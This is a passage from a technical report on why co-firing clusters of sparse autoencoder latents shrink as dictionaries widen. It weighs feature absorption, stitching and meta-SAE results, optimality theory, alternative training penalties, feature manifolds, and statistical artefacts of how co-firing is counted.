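Absorption could also happen one day latent at a time. If only the Monday latent absorbs the parent, the parent still fires on the 6,000 other names, the cluster shrinks to seven latents, and the remaining links strengthen from 1/7 to 1/6. As more days absorb the parent, the cluster shrinks to the parent and one day, with a Jaccard similarity of 1, and disappears when that day absorbs the parent too. Averaged over many concepts, this would look like the fall in mean cluster size that Clarke and colleagues measured. If the parent instead stopped firing on a random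 half of every day's names, the Jaccard similarity would drop only from 0.143 to 0.125. The effect on clusters therefore depends on whether the parent stops firing on all of one day's names or on some of every day's names.

Prevalence levels off as dictionaries widen, so the number of clustered latents keeps growing, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this view. If absorption is steadily dissolving clusters, new ones must be forming even faster.

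There is some evidence of the first and last stages in GPT-2 small. In the comments under *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask report that one weekday latent at width 768 splits into latents for single days at width 49,152. They also plot some latents that cover several days. The broad latent's direction seems close to the average of the single-day directions, as absorption predicts. In the illustration, the average of seven merged directions has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the weekday direction, while the average of seven pure day directions would be at right angles to it. However, they don't describe an intermediate width with a weekday parent and seven children. The layer-0 cluster of day latents comes closest, but its hub tracks a missing leading space.

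### The first-letter experiment

Telling absorption from isolation requires a concept whose true instances are known in advance. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to name. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, using 80% of the tokens and keeping 20% for testing. They then searched every Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionary of about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the latent most similar to each probe. One or two candidates usually stood out.

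No dictionary's letter latents classified tokens as well as the probes did. At low L0 the latents had high precision and low recall, so they seldom fired on words with the wrong letter but missed many with the right one. At high L0 the pattern reversed. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, though the best L0 varied by letter.

The "short" example comes from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 3 with an L0 of 59. The dictionary's "starts with S" latent fires on most S words and has an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It doesn't fire on "short", but a latent for that word does. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts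 with S" to the reconstruction.

To check that the model uses this information, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter dropped. The drop was by far the largest for the "short" latent. After they deleted the S component from that latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

They turned this into an absorption rate in four steps:

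1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best one and add another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
2. Collect the tokens on which all the main latents are silent but the probe gets the letter right.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate which latent's removal harms the model's answer most. Count the token as absorbed if that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
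4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Chanin and colleagues published the rates only as plots. They tested layers 0 to 17, because after that the model has already moved the letter information from the word to the position where it answers, so removing a latent at the word has little effect. They also found absorption in dictionaries they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK ones. The measure probably misses a good deal of absorption, since it ignores cases where the parent latent still fires weakly or several latents share the absorbing.

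The best direct evidence for fragmentation is that some latents that seem to represent a clean, general concept fail to fire on some examples of it, where more specific latents fire instead. These failures become more common with greater width and greater sparsity, the same two changes that shrink clusters. The width effect is unlikely to be a side effect of sparsity, because Chanin and colleagues plotted both widths against L0.

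The fragmentation view explains the cluster counts much less well than it explains the first-letter results. The first-letter experiments compared two widths a factor of four apart, while the GPT-2 cluster measurements cover a factor of 64. First letters are also an extreme case of hierarchy, because the token determines its first letter, so any latent for a single word can absorb the latent for that word's first letter. Most concepts are less tightly tied to the words that express them.

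The Jaccard measure also gives weak links to parents with many children. If a parent has $n$ equally common children, its similarity to each of them is $1/n$. A letter latent covers many words, so if it had 500 equally common children, each link would have a weight of 0.002. Pruning the graph until its largest group has 200 latents probably removes such links whether or not absorption has occurred. The absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured could therefore be widespread and still remove few links from the clustering graph. It would matter more for parents with few children, such as weekdays, which they didn't test.

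More recently, Jin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and scored them with SAEBench, a public collection of tests for SAEs that includes an absorption measure. They used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token over a batch, instead of the exact number on each token. With an average of 100 active latents, the absorption score was 0.19 over five training runs. They used only one width for this comparison, so it doesn't test how absorption changes with width.

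### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Absorption affects concepts that the narrower dictionary already represented, but extra latents may also represent concepts it missed entirely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) introduces a method called stitching to distinguish these cases. Stitching adds a latent from a wide dictionary to a narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the narrow dictionary lacked, and if it rises, the narrow dictionary already had that information and the combined reconstruction counts it twice.

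They use cosine similarity as a shortcut for sorting latents. A latent is "novel" if its similarity with every latent in the narrower GPT-2 dictionary is at most 0.7, and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise. For Gemma Scope they lower the threshold to 0.4. Bussmann and Leask's earlier post gives the counts for adding each latent of the 1,536-wide GPT-2 dictionary to the 768-wide one.

| Type of latent | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
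| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 | 879 |

By these counts 43% of the wider dictionary's latents are novel, although the post's summary gives 35%. One novel latent fires on "make sure", and its closest match in the narrower dictionary has a similarity of only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrower dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. Random differences between training runs can't explain this many novel latents, since Leask and colleagues found a match for 94% of latents when they compared dictionaries of equal width. A large part of the extra width therefore goes to new information, which wouldn't happen if widening a dictionary only fragmented its concepts.

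The other 879 latents fit the fragmentation view better. Leask and colleagues connected each one to the narrow latents it resembles and swapped the connected groups. The swaps almost always lowered L0. They report that the swaps also improve reconstruction on average, but in their plots of single swaps the error usually rises. The main gain is in sparsity, as one would expect if the wide dictionary represented the same information with more specialised latents. Some reconstruction latents resemble several narrow latents at once, such as a "blue square" latent that combines "blue" and "square".

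The number of active latents (L0) suggests a mixture of the two processes. Stitching in novel latents raises L0, and swaps lower it. In the GPT-2 suite that Clarke and colleagues used, L0 without any strength cut-off rises from 35 at width 768 to 42 at width 3,072, then stays between 42 and 44 up to width 98,304. If the extra latents had mostly merged old ones, L0 should have fallen.

However, stitching can count a latent that causes absorption as novel. In the derivation above, the merged latent has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with its parent. If the narrow dictionary has only the parent latent, it reconstructs $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ as $\mathbf{p}$, with a squared error of 1. Stitching in the merged latent changes the reconstruction to $2\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, and the squared error is still 1. If the child feature is stronger than the parent, the similarity drops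 below 0.7 and stitching reduces the error, so the latent counts as novel. A latent like the one for "short" would probably end up in this group. It adds information about a particular word, but in the wide dictionary it also stops a general latent from firing on that word. The 43% is therefore compatible with a fair amount of absorption.

Leask and colleagues' other method breaks down the latents of a wide SAE using a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, with about four meta-latents active per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test whether such breakdowns make sense in general, they gave GPT-4o mini the descriptions of a latent's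 meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time on 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary 3,072-wide GPT-2 dictionary. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with their closest matches from an ordinary dictionary of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. This supports the idea that many latents in wide dictionaries are combinations of concepts that narrower dictionaries represent separately.

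But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the wide dictionary's directions. The rest could be information specific to Einstein, or just error. A latent can also break down into recognisable parts without replacing the latents for those parts. If the wide dictionary has a "scientist" latent that still fires on Einstein's name, nothing has been lost, but the meta-SAE analysis didn't check for this. Levinson (2026), whose method in *MetaSAEs* builds on these breakdowns, grants that an Einstein latent may still be a good use of a dictionary entry.

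Tests on practical tasks don't settle whether wider dictionaries fragment concepts either. Leask and colleagues built classifiers from the single best latent in each GPT-2 dictionary for eight datasets, covering properties such as the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The effect of width on accuracy differed between datasets, whereas accuracy should decline with width if wider dictionaries steadily fragmented these concepts, and improve if they steadily isolated them. On a different test, which measures how well removing latents erases one concept without disturbing others, wider dictionaries tended to score worse, but not with every increase in width.

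### What an optimal dictionary rules out

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, gives a more general reason to expect hierarchies to break up. Dorrell asks what must be true of a dictionary with an L1 penalty and unit-length directions if no small change can lower its loss. The analysis leaves out the encoder and uses the best possible latent strengths for each token.

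For two latents $P$ and $C$, the condition is simple. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions and $\bar{z}_C$ the average strength of $C$ over all tokens, including those where it is silent. Let $z_C^{*}$ be the highest strength that $C$ reaches on tokens where $P$ is silent. Provided that the two are sometimes silent together, Dorrell's condition reduces to

$$z_C^{*} \;\geq\; (1 - \cos\theta)\,\bar{z}_C.$$

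If $C$ is a strict child of $P$, it never fires while $P$ is inactive, so $z_C^{*} = 0$. The inequality then holds only if $\cos\theta = 1$, meaning the two latents point in the same direction. A strict parent and child with different directions therefore cannot both belong to an optimal dictionary.

Feature splitting drops the parent and keeps a set of children that never fire together, while absorption keeps the parent for the cases that no child covers. Dorrell describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others". On this account, an optimal dictionary cannot contain a parent with seven strict children.

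Dorrell tested the condition on ReLU dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations in 14 million pairs drawn from about 3,700 of the more active latents. The same latents did produce violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so the test can detect them.

However, two latents could satisfy the condition even if they fire together 99% of the time. Suppose they are at right angles and the child fires on one token in 1,000 at a strength of 1. Its average strength is 0.001, so a single ordinary firing without the parent is enough to meet the condition. The layer-0 weekday cluster should also satisfy it, since the hub fires on Tuesdays without the Monday latent, and the Monday latent fires without the hub when the name has a leading space. The theory explains the loss of clusters that depend on a strict parent, but it doesn't rule out clusters of latents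 that overlap heavily without one containing the other. Nobody has counted how many of the measured clusters are of each kind.

The second part of Dorrell's argument concerns very wide dictionaries. Suppose a token activates two latents. A single latent pointing at that token could reconstruct it just as well with a lower L1 penalty, because the sum of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their combined lengths. This is the same reduction as in the $\sqrt{2}$ versus 2 comparison, but it doesn't require a hierarchy. With unlimited latents, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent, except that points in the same direction from the decoder's offset can share one and points very close to the offset need none.

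Gao and colleagues raised this extreme as a thought experiment, but according to Dorrell's result, the L1 objective pushes dictionaries towards it as width grows. The training objective alone could therefore produce a steady decline in clusters, so researchers can't take such a decline as a sign that the dictionary is approaching the model's true concepts.

Real dictionaries are far from the limit of one active latent per token. GPT-2's 98,304-wide dictionary still has about 44. Training may also not reach the optimum. In the toy experiment from *Beyond a Bag of Features*, latents for separate features kept firing together in wide dictionaries even though merged latents would have had a lower L1 penalty. Dorrell's conditions are specific to the L1 penalty, so they apply more directly to the GPT-2 suite than to Gemma Scope.

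### Training against overlap

If the sparsity penalty causes the fragmentation, a different objective should reduce it without any change in width. Jin and colleagues tested this by adding a second penalty, C²R. They pair each latent with the one whose direction is most similar, compute the L2 norm of each latent's activations over a batch of tokens, and penalise the sum of the two norms. They weight the penalty by the pair's squared cosine similarity, so it is zero for latents at right angles.

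Taking the square root over a whole batch reverses the preference for absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the parent feature is present on 25 of every 100 tokens and the child on 5 of those 25. The L1 penalty is 30 with separate latents and about 27 with absorption, so it favors absorption. The sum of square roots is $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.2$ with separate latents and $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.6$ with absorption, so it favors separate latents, and weighting by similarity widens the gap further. The reversal requires the parent to appear often enough without the child. Jin and colleagues found that this condition held for 88% of the absorption pairs they examined.

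With 65,536 latents and an average of 100 active, the extra penalty cut the absorption score from 0.19 to 0.07 and barely changed reconstruction quality. Matryoshka dictionaries, which train nested sub-dictionaries together to preserve general latents, scored 0.04 but reconstructed slightly less well. Much of the absorption at this width is therefore avoidable, which supports the claim that the sparsity objective, and not width alone, causes it.

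The effect of C²R on clusters is harder to predict. Jin and colleagues say it penalises similar latents that are active together, which suggests fewer links. But undoing absorption makes a parent latent fire again on its children's tokens, which should restore links. Jin and colleagues report how similar the latents' directions are, but not how often the latents fire together.

Levinson trained a small meta-SAE alongside the main dictionary and penalised the main dictionary for any direction that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild from shared parts. Levinson measured co-firing as the absolute value of $\varphi$, the correlation between two latents' on–off patterns, averaged over all pairs. $\varphi$ is 0 for latents that fire independently. The dictionaries trained with and without the penalty on layer 20 of GPT-2 large both had 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64. The penalty lowered the average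 by 7.5% and raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. An automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248.

Training can reduce co-firing at a fixed width and L0, with no change in the language model. Some of the resulting splits look like improvements. An ordinary dictionary had one latent for the word "too", while the penalised one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too", which few people would call breaking up a concept. The fragmentation view is most convincing where a dictionary loses a general concept, but a drop in co-firing doesn't show whether that has happened or whether the split is useful.

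The size of Levinson's effect is uncertain. The 7.5% reduction is relative to a baseline dictionary with an average $|\varphi|$ of 0.00227, which puts the penalised dictionary at about 0.00210. Four other ordinary dictionaries, trained to check for random variation, averaged about 0.00215, so the reduction relative to them is only about 2%. The strongest penalties in the sweep raised co-firing. The average also covers about 209 million pairs of latents, nearly all with values close to zero, so it could fall by 7.5% without any cluster breaking up.

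## The view that clusters follow graded meanings and multi-dimensional features

The fragmentation view and its opposite, that wider dictionaries isolate the model's concepts, both assume that the model represents a list of separate concepts, which the latents either match or fail to match. On a third reading, some clusters exist because the model represents a range of values, or an object with several dimensions, with no natural boundaries between latents. A wider dictionary then only divides the same range more finely, with each latent firing on a smaller part of it.

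### Days of the week and uses of "how"

The eight-latent weekday cluster comes from a dictionary of 24,576 latents on layer 0 of GPT-2 small. Clarke and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the tokens that activate the cluster, and the second and third components arranged the days in a ring, in calendar order. Joshua Engels and others had reported a similar circle earlier in 2024. The plot by Clarke and colleagues has several concentric rings. Day names with a leading space form the outer and inner rings, and those without one form the middle ring. In the middle ring, the hub latent fires about as strongly as the latent for the specific day.

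The co-firing graph links only the hub to the day latents, so it does not contain this ring. Clarke and colleagues attribute the calendar order to the latents' directions, which the graph does not include. A wider dictionary could replace the hub with fourteen latents, one for each combination of day and spacing. All fourteen would then be isolated, but the ring in the model would not change. The months of the year form a similar hub cluster in the same layer, except that the latent for May is isolated.

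The "how" cluster, from layer 8, has five latents, and its tokens spread out between three uses: degree ("how difficult this issue is"), manner ("how doctors can ethically use") and direct question ("How did you guys meet?"). Near the extremes, one latent dominates, or two for manner. Phrases such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, lie in between. On these, the activation is split between the latents for the two extremes, and the rest of the cluster fires weakly. A Gemma cluster for possessive apostrophes behaves similarly. As the possessor changes from a named person to a generic one such as "the sellers", one latent weakens roughly linearly and another strengthens.

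Clarke and colleagues suggest that the mixture may express the model's uncertainty about the meaning, but they did not test this by intervening on the latents. A simpler explanation is that the dictionary needs both latents to reconstruct an activation vector that lies between their directions, whether or not the model uses that in-between position. This would produce the same plots.

### Should ambiguous clusters grow?

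The two clusters lead to different predictions about width. Clarke and colleagues call the weekday cluster compositional because each latent contributes one part of the description (the day, or the missing space). Clusters of this kind should shrink as the dictionary gets wider, as in the "red circle" example. They also describe a cluster of five latents that separates positions within the roughly ten characters at the end of a shortened web address. A larger dictionary could have one latent for each position.

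For an ambiguous word, the cluster may instead grow, because more latents may have to fire together on a token as its possible meanings split into finer ones. Clarke and colleagues also consider the opposite outcome, in which a very wide dictionary has a latent for every ambiguous combination of meanings. They point out that such latents could no longer represent the relative weight of each meaning, and that absorption could complicate either outcome.

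They left testing the prediction to future work, and their counts pool all the clusters. None of the three later papers discussed below sorts clusters by cause either. The pooled decline in cluster size shows only that any growing clusters do not dominate the average. One could test the prediction directly in the GPT-2 suite by finding the "how" cluster at each of the seven widths, using the same cut-off, and counting its latents.

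### Covering a circle with 7 latents, then 70

Suppose the model represents some property as a circle, with tokens spread evenly around it. If $N$ latents are equally spaced around the circle and each fires on an arc twice as long as the spacing, every token activates two of them.

| | 7 latents | 70 latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spacing between latents | 51.4° | 5.1° |
| Arc on which each latent fires | 102.9° | 10.3° |
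| Neighbours it co-fires with | 2 | 2 |
| Latents on the circle it never fires with | 4 | 67 |
| Jaccard similarity with each neighbour | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of the circle's tokens on which a neighbouring pair co-fires | 1/7 | 1/70 |

Latents fire together only where their arcs overlap, and both the overlap and the arcs shrink tenfold, so the Jaccard similarity does not change. In general, if each arc is $c$ times as long as the spacing between neighbouring latents, a latent's similarity with its $j$-th neighbour is $(c-j)/(c+j)$ for $j < c$, which does not depend on the number of latents.

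With any cut-off below 1/3, the links join the whole circle into one cluster, which grows from 7 latents to 70, the opposite of the measured trend. If the circle had 300 latents, the 200-latent limit would force the cut-off above 1/3, and because all the links have the same weight, all 300 latents would become isolated at once. Below that limit, covering can shrink clusters only if the arcs narrow faster than their spacing does.

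Whether neighbouring latents co-fire depends on the sparsity penalty. When a token lies between two neighbouring directions, at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearer one, the nearer latent alone leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$, and the two together reconstruct the token exactly. If the penalty adds a fixed amount for each active latent, as in JumpReLU dictionaries, activating the second latent lowers the loss only when $\sin^2\varphi$ exceeds that amount. Since $\varphi$ is at most half the spacing between directions, the second latent can reduce the error by at most 0.188 with 7 latents and 0.002 with 70. With a penalty of 0.01 per active latent, neighbours therefore co-fire on some tokens in the narrow dictionary but on none in the wide one.

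An L1 penalty works differently because it grows with activation strength. The second latent takes over some of the first one's strength, so the extra penalty for using it falls along with the benefit. With $\lambda = 0.1$, both neighbours are active at the optimal strengths over about 95% of the gap between them at either width, so their Jaccard similarity stays near 1/3. (A trained encoder may not reach the optimal strengths.) The same circle would therefore give a cluster that grows in an L1 dictionary and dissolves in a JumpReLU dictionary. Clusters shrank in both the GPT-2 and the Gemma dictionaries, so simple covering can't be the main cause of the GPT-2 decline.

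### How many latents will a curve take up?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked how a dictionary should divide its latents between ordinary features and feature manifolds, which are curves or surfaces on which the model arranges the values of one feature. When they trained ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents rose, and levelled off only after dozens. They worry that a wide dictionary could use its extra latents to cover common manifolds more finely instead of representing rare features it has not yet captured.

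To make this precise, they assume that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. (They acknowledge that absorption violates this.) The total loss is then

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = M,$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains on it. For an ordinary feature, one latent is enough, so the best use of $M$ latents is to represent the $M$ most common features. For a curve, suppose that the loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If every feature is a curve, the best allocation depends on which exponent is larger:

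- If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features represented grows in proportion to $M$.
- If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $M^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so the latents per feature pile up.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary widened 64-fold, as in the GPT-2 suite, would represent only about 18 times as many features. In a simulation with one curve among otherwise ordinary features, Michaud and colleagues found that a dictionary of 100 million latents could represent only 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents would lie on the curve.

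Nobody knows the real exponents. On points from hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05. For $\alpha$, they ranked the latents of some Gemma Scope dictionaries by firing frequency and found that frequency falls with rank to the power of −0.57 to −0.74. They define this power as $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be between −0.43 and −0.26, which is in the harmless range if taken at face value. They instead read the result as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, which would be the harmful case. I put little weight on either reading, because both equate the frequencies of latents with the frequencies of features. A second estimate, which Michaud and colleagues call highly speculative, takes exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 from how language models improve with size.

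Their toy experiments contain a better argument against the worry. When the points also varied in intensity, between 0.5 and 2 times the circle's radius, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. This is probably because each latent has one fixed threshold, so it can't cover the same narrow arc at every intensity. A latent that fires within 5° of its direction at intensity 1 fires within 60° at intensity 2 and never at intensity 0.5. Latents with no threshold avoid this problem because each fires on half the circle at every intensity. Four are enough for a circle, and each has a Jaccard similarity of 1/3 with two others, so the cluster would have four latents at any width. Real activations also seem to vary in intensity. For instance, the weekday latents fire more strongly on " Friday" than on " Fri".

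Michaud and colleagues also looked directly for curves covered by many latents, where each latent should point in almost the same direction as its nearest neighbour. Few latents in the layer-12 Gemma Scope dictionaries did. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, the level expected if about 26 or more latents were spread around a circle. In the one dictionary they examined further, with about 262,000 latents, the neighbour was dead in every case. Finely covered circles therefore appear to be rare in Gemma. The check is weaker for surfaces with more dimensions, where thousands of latents can share a feature without being close to each other, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question unresolved.

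### Subspace-aware dictionaries

A stronger claim, that sparse autoencoders must split multi-dimensional features, comes from Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. If a feature has $d$ dimensions and the dictionary may use at most $k < d$ latents on it at a time, then the number of latents needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as

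$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $t$ is the feature's intensity. For a circle with one active latent and an error of 10%, this comes to 32 evenly spaced latents. If two can be active, four latents rebuild the circle exactly. The count explodes only when the dictionary cannot afford to activate as many latents as the feature has dimensions.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared this scaling with 726 time-related components, reconstructed by a GPT-2 dictionary, that take up about ten dimensions. The worst error fell slowly as the number of allowed directions increased. In ten dimensions with one active latent, the formula implies that halving the error requires 512 times as many latents.

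Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that adding a direction between the existing ones lowers the L1 loss even when the existing latents already span the feature. This is the same $\sqrt{2}$ saving behind absorption, and it seems to contradict the plateau at two latents per dimension. But the proof assumes a single intensity and the best possible strengths, which are the conditions under which narrow arcs work. They acknowledge that it does not show that training a TopK dictionary must end in fragmentation.

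Their synthetic experiment shows how much the results depend on L0. They built activations from 256 known features of 1 to 16 dimensions each, with four active at a time, and trained TopK dictionaries of 4,096 latents on them. The table gives the number of latents that account for 90% of the dictionary's contribution to each feature.

| Feature dimension | L0 of 64 | L0 of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
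| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 |

Most of the entries are close to two latents per dimension, where the toy dictionaries of Michaud and colleagues levelled off. The exception is the 16-dimensional features at an L0 of 32, which allows an average of eight active latents per feature. There, the dictionary spread each feature over hundreds of latents but still explained only 47% of its variance, down from 93%. So large-scale covering did occur, but at a fixed width, when too few latents could be active.

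Dalili and Mahdavi grouped the latents of published GPT-2 and Mistral-7B dictionaries by the similarity of their directions. For each group of more than three latents, they divided the number of latents by the number of PCA dimensions needed to capture 80% of the group's variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. Even mutually perpendicular directions would score between 1.25 and 1.5, because PCA removes the mean and the last 20% of variance doesn't count, so a ratio above 1 isn't enough to show that latents share a smaller space. Mistral's 1.67 is only a little above that baseline. A circle covered by 70 latents would score 35, so the typical group covers its space much less densely. The groups are based on direction rather than co-firing. They also come from only one dictionary per model, so they can't show a trend with width.

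The proposed remedy, SASA, replaces single latents with groups of directions that switch on together, and limits the number of active groups. On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi compared 4,096 groups of six directions with ordinary dictionaries of 24,576 latents at an L0 of 120. On ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and countries, SASA's average absorption score was 24%, compared with 46% for the best ordinary dictionary. One group responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each kind in its own region. In Mistral-7B, removing the subspace of the month group cut the probability the model assigned to month names from 86% to 41%, while removing control subspaces changed it by less than two percentage points. The model therefore relies on that subspace, although the test doesn't show that it uses the circular order of the months.

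### Curves that leave no clusters

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways in which a dictionary can represent a curve, and each leaves a different trace in the co-firing data:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed set of latents spans the whole curve. They fire together on all of it, which gives strong positive links.
- **Shattering.** Each latent has its own stretch, and latents for different stretches almost never fire together.
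- **Dilution.** Many partly redundant latents overlap, which gives a mixture of positive and negative links.

In their synthetic tests, the regime depended on the number of active latents, with shattering when very few were active, capture at intermediate numbers, and dilution when many were active. A graph that keeps only high Jaccard similarities would show a captured curve as a cluster and a shattered one as isolated latents, so a cluster can disappear even though the graded object remains.

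Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of dictionary on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, at two widths and with 64, 128 or 256 active latents. None of the dictionaries captured curves compactly. Along the curve for years, most had some latents that fired every ten years, representing the last digit, and others that represented the decade. For the days of the week, different latents dominated different regions. Overall, Bhalla and colleagues place these dictionaries in the dilution regime.

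They also tested which measure best groups related latents, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Conditional co-firing did well, as did a statistical model that separates direct interactions between latents from the effect of firing often. Similarity of directions failed. The test covered only nine latents, but its result is a reason to doubt that the direction-based groups in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B are the same as co-firing clusters.

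### Reading the latents one at a time

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that a single latent gives only a narrow view, and that only the whole group on a curve carries the curve's geometric meaning. Clarke and colleagues had earlier reported, however, that most latents in their clusters remain interpretable individually. The Friday latent fires on Friday, and the "how" latents fire only on their own uses of the word. Even the mixtures in the Gemma cluster for phrases such as "some of" and "all of" can be predicted from what each latent does alone. The latents for years seem to fit this too, since "ends in 7" is a readable label.

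The SASA comparison had mixed results. GPT-4o mini predicted when a unit would fire from a written description of it, and was right 86–88% of the time for ordinary latents and 83% for SASA groups, so single latents were slightly easier to describe. But when Dalili and Mahdavi predicted which member of a family a token named, one SASA group of six directions gave 86% accuracy, while up to six ordinary latents gave at most 69%. The ordinary dictionaries reached 87% with up to 24 latents, so they also contained the information, but it was spread over more latents.

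The exceptions, such as the weekday hub, are latents whose individual labels are wrong, not just incomplete. In layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found three latents whose strongest activations were all on the word "first". When they gave the model equal numbers of each ordinal from "zeroth" to "tenth", one latent fired most strongly on "first", but the other two fired about equally on all the ordinals.

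## How much of the decline comes from the way co-firing is counted

All three readings offer explanations for why clusters get smaller and rarer as a dictionary widens, but part of that decline would appear even if width did not change how latents relate to one another. The GPT-2 dictionaries differ 64-fold in size, but Clarke and colleagues used the same 2.048 million tokens, activation cut-off and limit of 200 latents on the largest cluster for all of them. The calculations below are this report's own unless a source is named. They assume an L0 of 30 at every width, which is about right for the wide dictionaries and too high for the narrowest.

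### What width does to an average pair

If 30 latents out of $M$ fire on each token, the average latent fires at a rate of $p = 30/M$. Two such latents that fire independently co-fire at a rate of $p^2$:

$$\left(\frac{30}{768}\right)^2 \approx 0.0015, \qquad \left(\frac{30}{49{,}152}\right)^2 \approx 0.00000037.$$

The second rate is $64^2 = 4{,}096$ times lower than the first. The chance-level Jaccard similarity also depends only on $p$. Both latents fire on a share $p^2$ of the tokens, and at least one fires on a share $2p - p^2$, so

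$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

This is about 0.020 at width 768 and 0.0003 at width 49,152. The last column of the table shows how many times more often than chance two average latents must co-fire to reach a Jaccard similarity of $J = 0.1$. This factor is $2J/\big((1+J)\,p\big)$.

| Width | Average firing rate | Chance co-firings per million tokens | Chance Jaccard | Lift needed for a Jaccard of 0.1 |
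| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 3.9% | 1,526 | 0.020 | 4.7 |
| 3,072 | 0.98% | 95 | 0.0049 | 19 |
| 12,288 | 0.24% | 6.0 | 0.0012 | 74 |
| 49,152 | 0.061% | 0.37 | 0.0003 | 298 |

The average pair co-fires less in a wide dictionary whether or not its latents are independent. On a token with exactly 30 active latents, $30 \times 29/2 = 435$ pairs co-fire, whichever latents they are. There are 294,528 possible pairs in the narrowest dictionary and 1.2 billion in the widest, so the average observed rate falls about 4,100-fold even if the wide dictionary is full of clusters. Clarke and colleagues report that the co-firing rate drops at every step in width in both models, but this drop alone provides almost no evidence about clusters. If the narrowest dictionary had only 20 active latents, the rate would still fall about 1,800-fold.

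The falling chance level affects clusters through the cut-off for linking two latents. With a Jaccard cut-off of 0.1, a pair would need to co-fire five times as often as chance to be linked in the narrowest dictionary, and about 300 times as often in the widest. A constant cut-off gets stricter with width when judged by lift, which exaggerates the decline, but stays equally strict when judged by the share of firings that two latents have in common. In practice the search finds a new cut-off for each dictionary. Clarke and colleagues don't list these cut-offs, so a reader can't tell whether the standard rose or fell.

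Firings aren't spread equally across real latents either. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a TopK dictionary in which each latent would fire on one token in eight if they were. About three quarters of its latents fired far less often than that, and a minority fired far more. Suppose that 10% of the latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries produce 90% of the firings. Two of these busy latents would have a chance-level Jaccard similarity of 0.21 at width 768 and 0.003 at width 49,152. In the narrowest dictionary, chance alone could then produce links as strong as some real ones, which also exaggerates the decline.

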